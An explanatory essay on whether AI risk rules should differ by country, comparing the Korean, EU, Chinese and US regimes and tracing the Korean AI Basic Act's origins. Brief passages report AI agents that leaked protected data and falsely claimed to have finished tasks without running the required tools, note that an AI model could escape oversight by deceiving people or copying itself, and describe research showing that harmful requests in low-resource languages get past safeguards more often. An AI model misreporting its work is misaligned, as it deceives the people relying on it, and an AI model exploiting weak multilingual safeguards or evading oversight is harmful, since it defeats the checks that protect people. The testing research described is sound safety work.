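# Whether AI risk governance must be tailored to national institutional contexts

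## What it means to tailor AI rules to a country

AI risk governance aims to limit the harm that artificial intelligence can do, through laws, technical standards, safety tests and the public bodies that run them. Some scholars and governments hold that it succeeds only when each country tailors its rules to its own institutions, industry, administrative capacity and political aims. Others argue that AI risks cross borders and call for one international standard.

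The differences between countries are easiest to see when the product is the same. Suppose a developer releases the same frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) in Seoul, Brussels, Beijing and San Francisco on the same day. Training it took 3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit in which several laws measure training computation.

That figure is thirty times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk". The developer must assess and reduce the risks and answer to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, but as 윤 (2026) explains in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, the extra safety duties apply only if the model also uses state-of-the-art technology and threatens serious harm to basic rights. In China, the developer must pass a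 security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator if the public can use the service, regardless of the amount of computing. California law requires the developer to disclose how it handles catastrophic risk, while the US federal government only asks to see the model before release.

If the model were trained with only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU duties would still apply, the Korean and Californian duties on frontier models would not, and the Chinese duties would not change.

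The developer may be able to satisfy all four without changing the model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing views on this. In the first, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, which costs little because the model, the expensive part, is already built. In the second, the safety measures that the EU expects apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost too much and developers would sell the European version everywhere.

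### Rules on uses and rules on models

Most AI law began by regulating particular uses of AI. Lawmakers list settings in which a wrong output can hurt someone and put duties on the firms active there. The EU calls AI systems used in these settings high-risk, and South Korea calls them high-impact. The list in Article 2 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations, hiring, loan decisions, transport and the assessment of school pupils.

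A rule on models applies earlier, to the firm that trains the model, regardless of how the model is later used. Such rules exist because training determines what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. A model that can help someone design a weapon still has that ability in a hospital chatbot, and an inspector who looks only at the hospital may never see it.

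A bank in Busan might screen loan applicants with software built on an American model. The software firm is the provider, the bank is the deployer, the applicant is the affected person, and the company that trained the model is further up the supply chain, in another country. A rule on uses reaches the bank and the software firm through supervisors they already deal with, while a rule on models has to reach the American company. Both kinds of rule can apply to one product. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system in South Korea can fall under both Article 32, on high-performance models, and Articles 33 to 35, on high-impact uses.

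For most governments, the model developer is a foreign firm. Schwab and colleagues call a jurisdiction an AI middle power if it hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market or rule-maker, and they include South Korea and the EU. In the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, bans on uses of AI outnumbered bans on AI capabilities by nearly four to one.

### Binding law and guidance

What a rule covers is separate from whether it is binding. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty for a firm that ignores it. Calling a document a statute or a voluntary code doesn't settle how binding it is either. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but the government relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure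 instead of fining companies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with a binding law.

Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these four areas. Most of the provisions were guidance, and only 22 percent were in binding law.

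One country's AI measures can affect users in others, as the United States shows. It has no comprehensive federal AI statute. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (*Federal Register*, 2026). The order asks developers to submit certain cutting-edge models to a group of federal agencies 30 days before release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes that review as voluntary, and the order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. But within weeks, according to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request, under protest, and the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models. Because Anthropic could not sort its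 users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July, when it restored worldwide access. Users in Seoul and Brussels lost access although neither Korean nor European authorities had acted.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, and the Ministry of Science and ICT wrote the detailed decree and enforces both. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, US government advice for exporters, reports that the ministry will mostly hold off on investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. Other ministries write AI rules for their own fields. *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (조, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, said in November 2026 that these ministries should use the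 Basic Act as their guide.

The EU has one AI Act for all member states but splits its enforcement between the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most uses. 이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that the AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and punish violations took effect in August 2026. A later regulation revised the Act's timetable for several duties on high-risk uses.

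China has no single AI statute. Its agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, have issued separate binding measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and, since 2023, generative AI services. In the United States, federal agencies apply older powers to AI and the states pass most of the binding law. That may change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under which the federal government could block a model and override state AI laws.

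The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Legal form | Trigger | Enforcing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree | Binding statute and decree, in force since 22 January 2026; most fines deferred for at least a year | Models: at least 10²⁶ FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and serious risk to basic rights, all three together. Uses: the high-impact list | Ministry of Science and ICT |
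| European Union | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice | Binding regulation that applies directly in every member state | Models: any general-purpose model, with extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP. Uses: the high-risk list | AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most uses |
| China | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, beside rules on algorithms and synthetic media | Binding administrative measures; no single AI statute | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |
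| United States | Executive Order 14409; California's Senate Bill 53 | The order is voluntary for developers; the Californian statute binds them | Order: certain cutting-edge models. California: more than 10²⁶ operations in training | Federal agencies review but do not license; California's Attorney General enforces the state law |

### The seven parts of a rule

An AI rule has seven parts: aim, trigger, duty, test method, reporting channel, enforcing body and sanction. A country can change one and keep the others, so asking whether the whole rule should be the same everywhere is too coarse. The EU's requirement that developers assess the risks of their most capable models has all seven parts. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) examines this requirement measure by measure.

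The *aim* is the harm that lawmakers want to prevent. Here it is systemic risk, which the AI Act defines as risk that comes from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread widely, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. The *trigger* is whatever brings a system under the rule, in this case the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP. The *duty* is what the developer must do, which under the Code of Practice is to identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable against criteria it has set in advance, and reduce them. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must keep the model off the market or restrict it, apply further safeguards and repeat the assessment.

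The *test method* is the way to find out whether the risk is present. The Code calls for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", such as benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. It also calls for access by independent outside evaluators. The *reporting channel* goes to the AI Office, which is also the *enforcing body*. The developer must send the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of the framework's confirmation. The *sanction* is a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

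South Korea's rule has the same seven parts as the EU's, but their content differs. Article 1 of the Basic Act aims both to protect human rights and dignity and to support "strengthening national competitiveness". The trigger has three conditions instead of one presumption. The duty is close to the European one, requiring developers to identify, assess and mitigate risks over the life of the system and to keep monitoring. The two rules differ more on the test method. Schwab and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures what a model does, from risk assessment, and they found no binding duty outside the EU for model developers to carry out evaluations. The Korean ministry has instead issued guidelines on advanced AI safety. Reports go to the ministry, which also enforces the rule.

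The penalties differ most. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, puts the maximum Korean fine at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The fine applies to failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative or disobeying an order from the minister. A developer that skips its risk assessment is therefore fined only if it then disobeys the minister's order to comply.

No government has fully specified a test method for its AI rules. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that none of the major frameworks defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or gives a way to verify that a system stays within it. A European and a Korean official could agree on a rule's aim, what triggers it and what duty it imposes, but still disagree about whether the same model passes.

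### Three meanings of "must"

The claim that AI rules must be tailored can mean three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. The Korean compute threshold is a good test case. It is ten times the European threshold, and IAPP interprets it as part of an effort by the ministry to bring as few firms as possible under the law.

On one reading, a rule must be tailored to a country to work there. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would have failed in South Korea, perhaps because it would have imposed duties on domestic firms that pose little danger, or given the ministry more files than it could read. This is a causal claim, so a single country that adopted a foreign threshold unchanged and got good results would count against it, at least for that part of the rule.

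A weaker reading is that tailoring is permissible. On this reading, South Korea was entitled to choose its own threshold, and other governments have no good grounds for complaint, even if 10²⁵ would have worked perfectly well. Test results cannot settle this claim. Harm to outsiders could count against it, if a high threshold in one country left people elsewhere exposed to a model that nobody had assessed.

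The remaining reading is a prediction that ministries, courts and industry lobbies will reshape any rule that comes from abroad. On this reading, Korea would have ended up with its own number whatever Brussels or an international body recommended. If that is right, standard-setters should expect variation, but it does not follow that the variation does any good. Someone who thinks a uniform threshold would be safer can accept the prediction and regret it. The claim that tailoring is needed is the strongest of the three, and it is usually what people have in mind when they oppose international standards.

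### Uniform standards, harmonisation and mutual recognition

The alternatives to tailoring differ in how much uniformity they require. A uniform standard applies the same requirement in the same words in every country that adopts it, as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP does in Portugal and Finland. Harmonisation makes different countries' rules the same or nearly so, as would happen if South Korea lowered its threshold to the European figure but kept its own ministry and fines. Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts the other's tests or approvals. For example, the EU's AI Office might accept a Korean laboratory's evaluation of a model as sufficient.

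In *AI Safety Forecast Report*, written for the Korea AI Safety Institute, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe a possible future without mutual recognition, in which the United States and China each certify AI systems and refuse to accept the other's certificates. Jang and colleagues expect that this "non-recognition regime" would damage the sharing of incident reports as well as trade.

These arrangements can apply to one part of a rule at a time. Two countries could share a test method and recognise each other's laboratories, yet set very different penalties for violations.

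### The two arguments

The case for tailoring rests on five premises.

1. Risks differ: the harm that AI is likely to do varies from country to country.
2. Institutions differ: courts, ministries and regulators in different countries would handle the same legal text differently.
3. Industries differ: some countries build frontier models and others mainly import and apply them.
4. Capacities differ: governments do not have the same staff, expertise, access and legal powers to carry out a rule.
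5. Political aims differ: governments want different things from AI and fear different things about it.

The argument for tailoring concludes that a rule works only when its designers fit it to the country where it will operate. This also assumes that differences between countries are large enough to change how a rule performs. Defenders seldom state this assumption, and it could hold for one part of a rule but not another. For example, differences in industry mostly affect the trigger and the duty, while differences in capacity mostly affect the test method and the enforcing body.

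Governments make parts of this argument themselves. In September 2026, after the heads of the leading American AI companies had called for slower development, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who enforces the AI Basic Act, rejected the idea for his own country. He relied on the industry premise, saying that a leading country adjusting its pace is entirely different from a country that is still catching up choosing to slow down, as quoted by 박 (2026) in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*. Two weeks later, at a seminar of the National AI Strategy Committee, an executive of the security firm Aim Intelligence made the capacity argument that the country needs its own ability to evaluate and control models while it pursues international cooperation, as 서 (2026) reported in *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위*. On political aims, Jang and colleagues briefly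 contrast the EU's focus on legal obligations and human rights with the United States' focus on voluntary standards and innovation and China's focus on control and social stability.

One argument for uniform AI rules is that the risks of frontier AI now spread across borders. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors come mainly from Chinese institutions and companies, makes this argument and calls for countries to coordinate testing, verification and incident reporting. Its survey of 24 countries also provides evidence for tailoring rules to each country, since fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Another argument is that rules which vary by country discourage investment in AI and should rest on international standards. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports this as the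 view of Amazon's cloud business, which sells in most of these markets and has an obvious interest.

1. The gravest risks of frontier AI cross borders, so one country's weak rule endangers others.
2. Developers release the same model in many countries, so a dangerous ability found in one place is present in all of them.
3. Where rules differ, developers can move their activity to the country with the laxest ones, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage.
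4. Separate rules make firms pay several times over to prove the same thing.
5. Governments can compare and trust one another's findings only if they define and test risks in the same way.

From these, advocates of uniformity conclude that countries should adopt one international standard for frontier AI.

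## Whether AI risks differ from country to country

The case for tailoring assumes that the harm AI is likely to do varies from country to country. Disaster planners divide risk into three parts. The *hazard* is the source of the harm, which for AI means what a model can do. *Exposure* is who and what the hazard reaches, and *vulnerability* is how badly it hurts them. The same earthquake kills more people under a city than under a desert, and more in a city of old brick buildings than in one built to withstand earthquakes.

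Each part of a risk can vary independently. If countries differ only in vulnerability, they may need different hospitals, courts or emergency plans, but they can still share one definition of a dangerous model. If the hazard differs, a safety test done in one country may not give another country's regulator the information it needs.

### Five risks

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each part varies for five risks that lawmakers often discuss.

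| Risk | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Nearly the same everywhere | Worldwide, if the disease spreads | Varies with health care and vaccine supply |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Nearly the same everywhere | Varies with the software and networks in use | Varies with backups and repair capacity |
| Hiring discrimination | Varies with local prejudices and language | Varies with how many employers use AI | Varies with legal remedies |
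| Sexual deepfakes | Nearly the same everywhere | Varies with how the images spread | Varies with policing, removal and stigma |
| Election manipulation | Varies somewhat with language | Varies with the electoral calendar and media | Varies with trust in news and how close the race is |

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so wherever that person lives, and an infectious disease can spread far beyond the country where an attacker releases it. Countries differ in vulnerability, since some can produce vaccines quickly and others have to wait for imports. That is a reason to spend more on public health, but it doesn't make the model more or less dangerous.

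The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that whether an answer gives an attacker meaningful help depends partly on local regulation, infrastructure, institutions and how attackers in the region behave. The same output could therefore be low-risk in one place and dangerous in another. The Forum concedes that more research is needed on how this applies to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and to cyberattacks. The argument seems weakest for a contagious disease, because an attacker only has to find one place where the help is useful, and the disease could spread from there.

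The risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks differs only partly from country to country. An attacker can use the same model against a power grid anywhere, but a software flaw matters only where people use that software. Kim Myung-joo, who heads the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government-funded body that tests AI models, wants to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack in a simulated environment, from finding a weakness to reaching the target. Countries could share such a test, but a government that wanted to know whether a model could attack its own water system would need a simulation that resembled that system.

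In hiring, even the hazard varies by country, because prejudices differ. A model can treat American racial groups fairly and still score a Korean applicant lower because of their home region. Exposure varies too, since a biased screening tool harms nobody in a country where employers don't use it. So does vulnerability, since a rejected applicant is better off where the law lets them demand an explanation.

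Sexual deepfakes are made with much the same tools everywhere, but the circumstances differ between countries. In 2024, fake sexual images of pupils and teachers spread widely through Telegram chat rooms in South Korea, and the National Assembly responded by making it a crime to possess or watch such material. People can be victims without ever having used AI themselves. Election manipulation also depends on local circumstances, even when the people behind it are abroad. South Korea bans deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, so the rule has to follow the national electoral calendar.

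### Safeguards in different languages

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but those refusals don't work equally well in every language. Regulators therefore can't assume that the same model is equally hazardous in Seoul and San Francisco.

The best-known evidence is from 2023, when Yong and colleagues put harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 in English and in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. GPT-4 gave usable help with less than 1 percent of the requests in English, and with 79 percent in at least one of several low-resource languages. In the same year, Deng and colleagues found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the figures are a poor guide to current failure rates. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) extends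 this work to Somali and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It measured refusals without using prompts crafted to defeat the safeguards, so the test is closer to what a normal Somali speaker would encounter.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint testing exercises by the international network of government AI safety institutes. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran a pilot in November 2024, and a larger group tested languages and cybersecurity in February 2025. The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The researchers found no later exercise.

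*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that, in the language test, the institutes gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists the ten languages as Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. For each language, the institutes measured how often the models refused and how often their answers were acceptable. Another language model graded the answers, and human annotators checked its grades.

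The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader both varied by language and type of harm. The grader's reliability may matter more for regulators. If the grader misgrades answers in Telugu, an institute with no Telugu speakers has no way to notice that the score is wrong. Both models dated from 2024, so the exercise is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is now.

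Work on agents, by contrast, suggests that risks are similar across countries. In June 2026 the Korean and Singaporean institutes published a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data. As 이나연 of ZDNet Korea reported, agents that were good at their tasks still looked up, passed on or disclosed information they should have protected, even when given normal instructions. Some claimed to have finished tasks without running the required tools. These look like general faults of the models, which an institute in any country could find.

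Kim thinks testing in Korean is still necessary. In a November 2026 interview with 김동원 of ZDNet Korea, he said that the same AI can get different safety scores in English and Korean, so foreign scores alone cannot show how it will behave for Korean users. Outsiders cannot easily tell how large that difference is, because the institute tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026 but published only their names and the subjects of the tests. It now plans to publish full results unless the developer objects.

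Kim still wants to bring the institute's testing criteria and methods into line with those of other major countries, so that those countries accept Korean results and firms don't have to repeat similar tests in each market.

Who is harmed by weak safeguards in one language depends on how the chatbot is used. A Korean teenager who asks about self-harm will probably ask in Korean, so weak Korean safeguards mainly hurt Koreans. But someone who wants help with a weapon can use whichever language has the weakest safeguards and translate the answer, which puts people in every country at risk. Americans therefore have as much reason as Somalis to want the Somali safeguards tested, though the testing requires local expertise.

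### Local lists of risks

A government or company that thinks its risks are distinctive can draw up its own list. The *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) describes how KT, a South Korean telecom company, did so.

KT's staff began with foreign and international material. They used a comparison of the AI policies of eight governments and sixteen companies, risk standards from MLCommons, a consortium of universities and companies, and the safety documents that OpenAI publishes with its models. They then compared these with the problems they expected in real services and settled on eleven categories in three groups:

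- **Content safety:** violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness.
- **Social and economic risks:** political and religious neutrality, anthropomorphism (an AI that claims feelings or rights), and sensitive uses such as specialist advice.
- **Legal and rights-related risks:** privacy, illegal or unethical content, copyright, and weaponization.

Each answer gets a severity score from 0 to 3, and only 0 counts as safe. KT wrote its own Korean test prompts. They include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would look safe on harmful prompts alone, even though it would be useless. Several people grade each answer independently, and KT repeats the grading if they disagree too much.

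Most of KT's headings would be familiar in any country. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a database from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Perhaps the only KT heading without a close match there is political and religious neutrality. KT leaves out several of MIT's subdomains, such as the concentration of power and the competitive pressure on developers to cut corners. These omissions make sense for a company that screens the output of its own products, but a government that copied KT's list would miss those risks.

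The specifically Korean parts of KT's list are mostly within its categories. The copyright category uses the definition in South Korean law. To test for bias, KT uses KoBBQ, which other researchers adapted from an American set of questions about social stereotypes. A model has to avoid the stereotyped answer in twelve categories, including prejudice based on a person's educational background or home region within Korea. A model could pass the American version and fail this one, so KoBBQ is the clearest evidence that a local list can cover a hazard that a foreign test would miss.

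The Korea AI Safety Institute built its list for a different purpose, to identify risks that need management at the national level. According to its *AI Safety Assessment*, it uses global discussions to decide which risks those are. It gives two examples, neither specific to South Korea: models that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

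The institute's AI Risk Map arranges risks by cause, stage and the actors involved, according to *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that worked on the map with the Koreans. MIT's database already sorts risks by how, when and why they arise, so the map's main contribution is practical: government and industry can use it to plan prevention and oversight for particular actors. At a workshop in January 2026 with American officials and researchers from two US national laboratories, the institute presented the map as a way to support national security. The participants agreed that AI security problems cross borders, as Korea AI Safety Institute's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) records.

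A local list can also give a familiar risk more weight. In his November interview, given on the day of South Korea's national university entrance exam, Kim worried about AI glasses that invigilators cannot tell from ordinary ones. KT's scheme would presumably class cheating as illegal or unethical content, a category that covers many other things. But cheating does much more damage to honest candidates in a country where one exam largely decides which university a student can attend.

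### What 272 experts expect

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the broadest set of expert judgements on the same 24 subdomains. The researchers surveyed 272 international experts, including staff of the Korean and British safety institutes, academics at universities such as Oxford and Tsinghua, government policymakers, and risk managers in large companies. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

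For each risk, the experts estimated how likely the harm was to reach each of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. If governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five still exceed 10 percent, including the risks from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 exceed 5 percent. These estimates are opinions, mostly from people who work on AI risk and may be more worried about it than others.

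The published averages don't show whether experts in different regions, such as Korea and the United States, disagree. They pool the whole panel, and the MIT team breaks the answers down by industry and type of actor, not by country.

The industry figures are indirect evidence about countries. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and rated hotels, restaurants and farming much lower. The MIT team defines vulnerability as exposure together with sensitivity to harm, which is broader than the definition in the table above. An economy built on banking and telecoms should then face more AI risk than one built on farming and tourism. But the researchers also concluded that sectors face overlapping risks. If the same is true of countries, they could still work from one list of risks, though they would differ in how much each risk matters to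 them.

The survey's definition of catastrophe also hides some variation between countries. A loss of $100 billion is less than half a percent of what the United States produces in a year, but more than most countries produce. A cyberattack could therefore ruin a small country without counting as a catastrophe.

In its recommendations for governments, the MIT team treats weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation, and competitive pressure as problems that extend beyond any one country. A country that regulates dangerous capabilities may still be at risk if others do not.

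### Capabilities that travel with the model

People who favour uniform standards reply that dangerous abilities come from training, so a model has them wherever it is used. If a developer in San Francisco finds that its model can plan a cyberattack, repeating the test in Korea would mostly add cost.

This reply is largely right about weapons and cyberattacks, but it is incomplete. Companies can give a model new abilities after its original training. A Korean firm that connects an American model to a payment system has built a system that the American tests did not cover. Countries also use different models. The Korean institute evaluates the models from a government project to develop domestic ones, and European regulators have little reason to test those models if Europeans don't use them. In both cases, however, the risk depends on which system people use, so the same Korean payment agent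 would be just as dangerous in Portugal.

AI risks therefore differ most from country to country in hiring discrimination, where regulators need local tests because the prejudices are local. With sexual deepfakes and election manipulation, exposure and vulnerability differ between countries, which supports local reporting channels, sanctions and platform duties more than a local definition of a dangerous model. For cyberattacks, countries can share tests of a model's capabilities but have to assess their own infrastructure. National differences give very little reason to tailor the governance of biological weapons risks, and even the need to test in many languages is a reason for countries to pool their work.

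The premise also does little to explain why South Korea's compute threshold is ten times Europe's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has the same abilities in both places, and no evidence on exposure or vulnerability suggests that it poses less risk to Koreans. If the higher threshold is justified, the reasons must lie in South Korea's institutions, industry, capacity or political aims.

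## How institutions change a borrowed law: South Korea

The second premise in the case for tailoring is that courts, ministries and regulators in different countries will apply the same legal text differently. Comparative lawyers have argued about this for fifty years under the term *legal transplants*, meaning laws or legal models that one country adopts from another. South Korea's AI Basic Act is a good test of the premise because its drafters modelled much of it on the EU's AI Act, and a Korean ministry then decided what the borrowed terms meant.

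### Do laws travel?

The Scottish legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that laws move easily between countries and that borrowing is the most common way for law to change. Much of Europe adopted Roman private law centuries after the western empire fell, and in 1926 Turkey adopted a civil code copied closely from Switzerland's. Watson concluded that a rule needs no close tie to the society that lives under it. In his account, lawyers with a problem look for a respectable rule from another country and often import it knowing little about how it works there. He thought the rule then changes, as a transplanted organ grows in its new body.

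Pierre Legrand's reply, *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), rests on his definition of a rule as a text together with the meaning that judges, officials and lawyers give it. They draw that meaning from their training, language and habits, so when another country borrows the text, its lawyers give it a different meaning. Legrand concludes that all that moves is "a meaningless form of words".

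This quarrel is partly about definitions. Both men accept that a borrowed text can work differently in the country that adopts it, and they disagree about whether it is still the same rule. But Legrand makes a much stronger claim about policy. If he is right, no international AI standard could mean the same thing in Seoul and Brussels, however carefully it was written.

Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard tried to measure the effect in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003). They compared 49 countries. Most had received their legal systems from abroad, and a few had developed theirs largely by themselves. They classed a receiving country as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, and as unreceptive otherwise.

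They measured how well each legal system worked with an index they called legality, built from five scores that run from 0 to 10:

Legality ≈ 0.38 × (efficiency of the courts) + 0.58 × (rule of law) + 0.50 × (absence of corruption) + 0.35 × (safety from expropriation) + 0.38 × (safety from broken government contracts)

The weights are chosen statistically so that the combined score captures most of the variation the five scores have in common. A country with the top mark on all five would score about 22. The main estimate was that unreceptive countries have markedly lower legality than the others, and that lower legality goes with lower national income. How a country received its law mattered more than whether the law was French, German or English in origin.

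The scores come largely from ratings of business risk, and a rich country may get good ratings because it is rich. The study is also weak evidence about a single statute, because it covers whole legal systems, mostly from the nineteenth century. Even if its findings are right, they don't show that tailoring is necessary, since a country whose lawyers already understand a foreign law might copy it unchanged and do well.

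### Who shaped the Korean Act

Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, gives the fullest account of the Act's origins in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Park has also taken part in the policymaking. He advised the ministry against the European model in 2021, belongs to a division of the presidential AI committee, and chaired the group whose draft became the prototype for the government's reform plan. Government grants, including some from the ministry he criticises, funded the research.

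South Korea had no common market that obliged it to match its neighbours' rules, so its choice of an EU-style law needs explaining. Park starts with the Ministry of Science and ICT. Several reorganisations between 2008 and 2017 joined a science ministry to the former Ministry of Information and Communication, which regulated telecom carriers. AI policy went to officials on the telecom side, who had already stretched a telecom statute to cover internet providers and digital platforms. Park argues that they wanted a single law for all AI because several ministries were competing for control of AI policy and such a law would put theirs in charge. He also grants them a more public-spirited motive. Korean media and voters tend to blame the government after an accident that no law had covered, so officials wanted a law quickly. His reading of their motives rests partly on his own observations,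 which outsiders can't easily check.

AI bills go to the National Assembly's committee for science, ICT, broadcasting and communications, where broadcasting leaves little attention for the other subjects. Three of the four main over-the-air broadcasters are state-owned, and the parties fight over who runs them. Of the committee's twenty members, eleven were former journalists and three had a background in science or technology. Park blames this limited expertise in science and technology for some of the Act's flaws, such as two paragraphs of Article 31 that impose nearly the same duty to label AI-generated content.

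Civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, wanted a law like the EU's that banned some practices outright. They didn't get the bans, but they were able to delay a bill. An early version included the principle that firms could launch products first and regulators would step in later. The groups criticized this principle, the National Human Rights Commission recommended removing it in 2023, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024. The next Assembly dropped the principle. Ministry officials have hinted to Park that they accepted the regulatory articles to win support for a law they wanted mainly as a way to promote the industry.

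South Korea also has large domestic platforms. In 2025 Naver had about 63 percent of the country's search market and Google 30 percent, while Kakao has almost all of the mobile messaging market. These firms welcomed the Act's subsidies but worried about its duties. Park considers their survival a critical reason South Korea could choose milder rules than the EU despite pressure from civic groups.

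The final bill merged nineteen proposals. The chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee urged colleagues to pass it first and fix anything unfinished later by amendment. The Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1. The drafters had borrowed from North American bills as well as from the EU. The term "high-impact AI" owes much to a Canadian bill that later expired, and the article on frontier systems drew partly on a Californian bill that the governor vetoed.

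### What the Act requires

The Act puts its duties on "AI business operators", a category that covers firms at several points in the supply chain, whereas the EU's law gives separate duties to providers, distributors and deployers. Unlike the EU's law, the Korean Act bans no uses of AI.

| Article | Applies to | Duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | High-impact and generative AI | Tell users in advance that a product runs on AI; mark AI-generated output, and do so clearly if it could pass for real | Fine for failing to tell users; an order to correct missing marks |
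| 32 | Systems that meet the frontier test | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life; monitor and respond to accidents; send the results to the ministry | Order to comply, then a fine for disobeying it |
| 33 | Any operator | Check before release whether the system is high-impact, with the option of asking the ministry | No fine of its own |
| 34 | High-impact AI | Run a risk management plan, explain results, protect users, keep a human in charge and keep records | Order to comply, then a fine for disobeying it |
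| 35 | High-impact AI | Make an effort to assess the effect on people's basic rights | None, but public agencies must favour products that have had an assessment |
| 36 | Large foreign operators | Appoint a representative in South Korea | Fine |

The ministry can inspect a firm's premises and demand its records when it suspects a breach of the labelling, frontier or high-impact duties. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* suggests this scope may be broader than that of the EU's law, because a firm might be covered without selling its system in South Korea.

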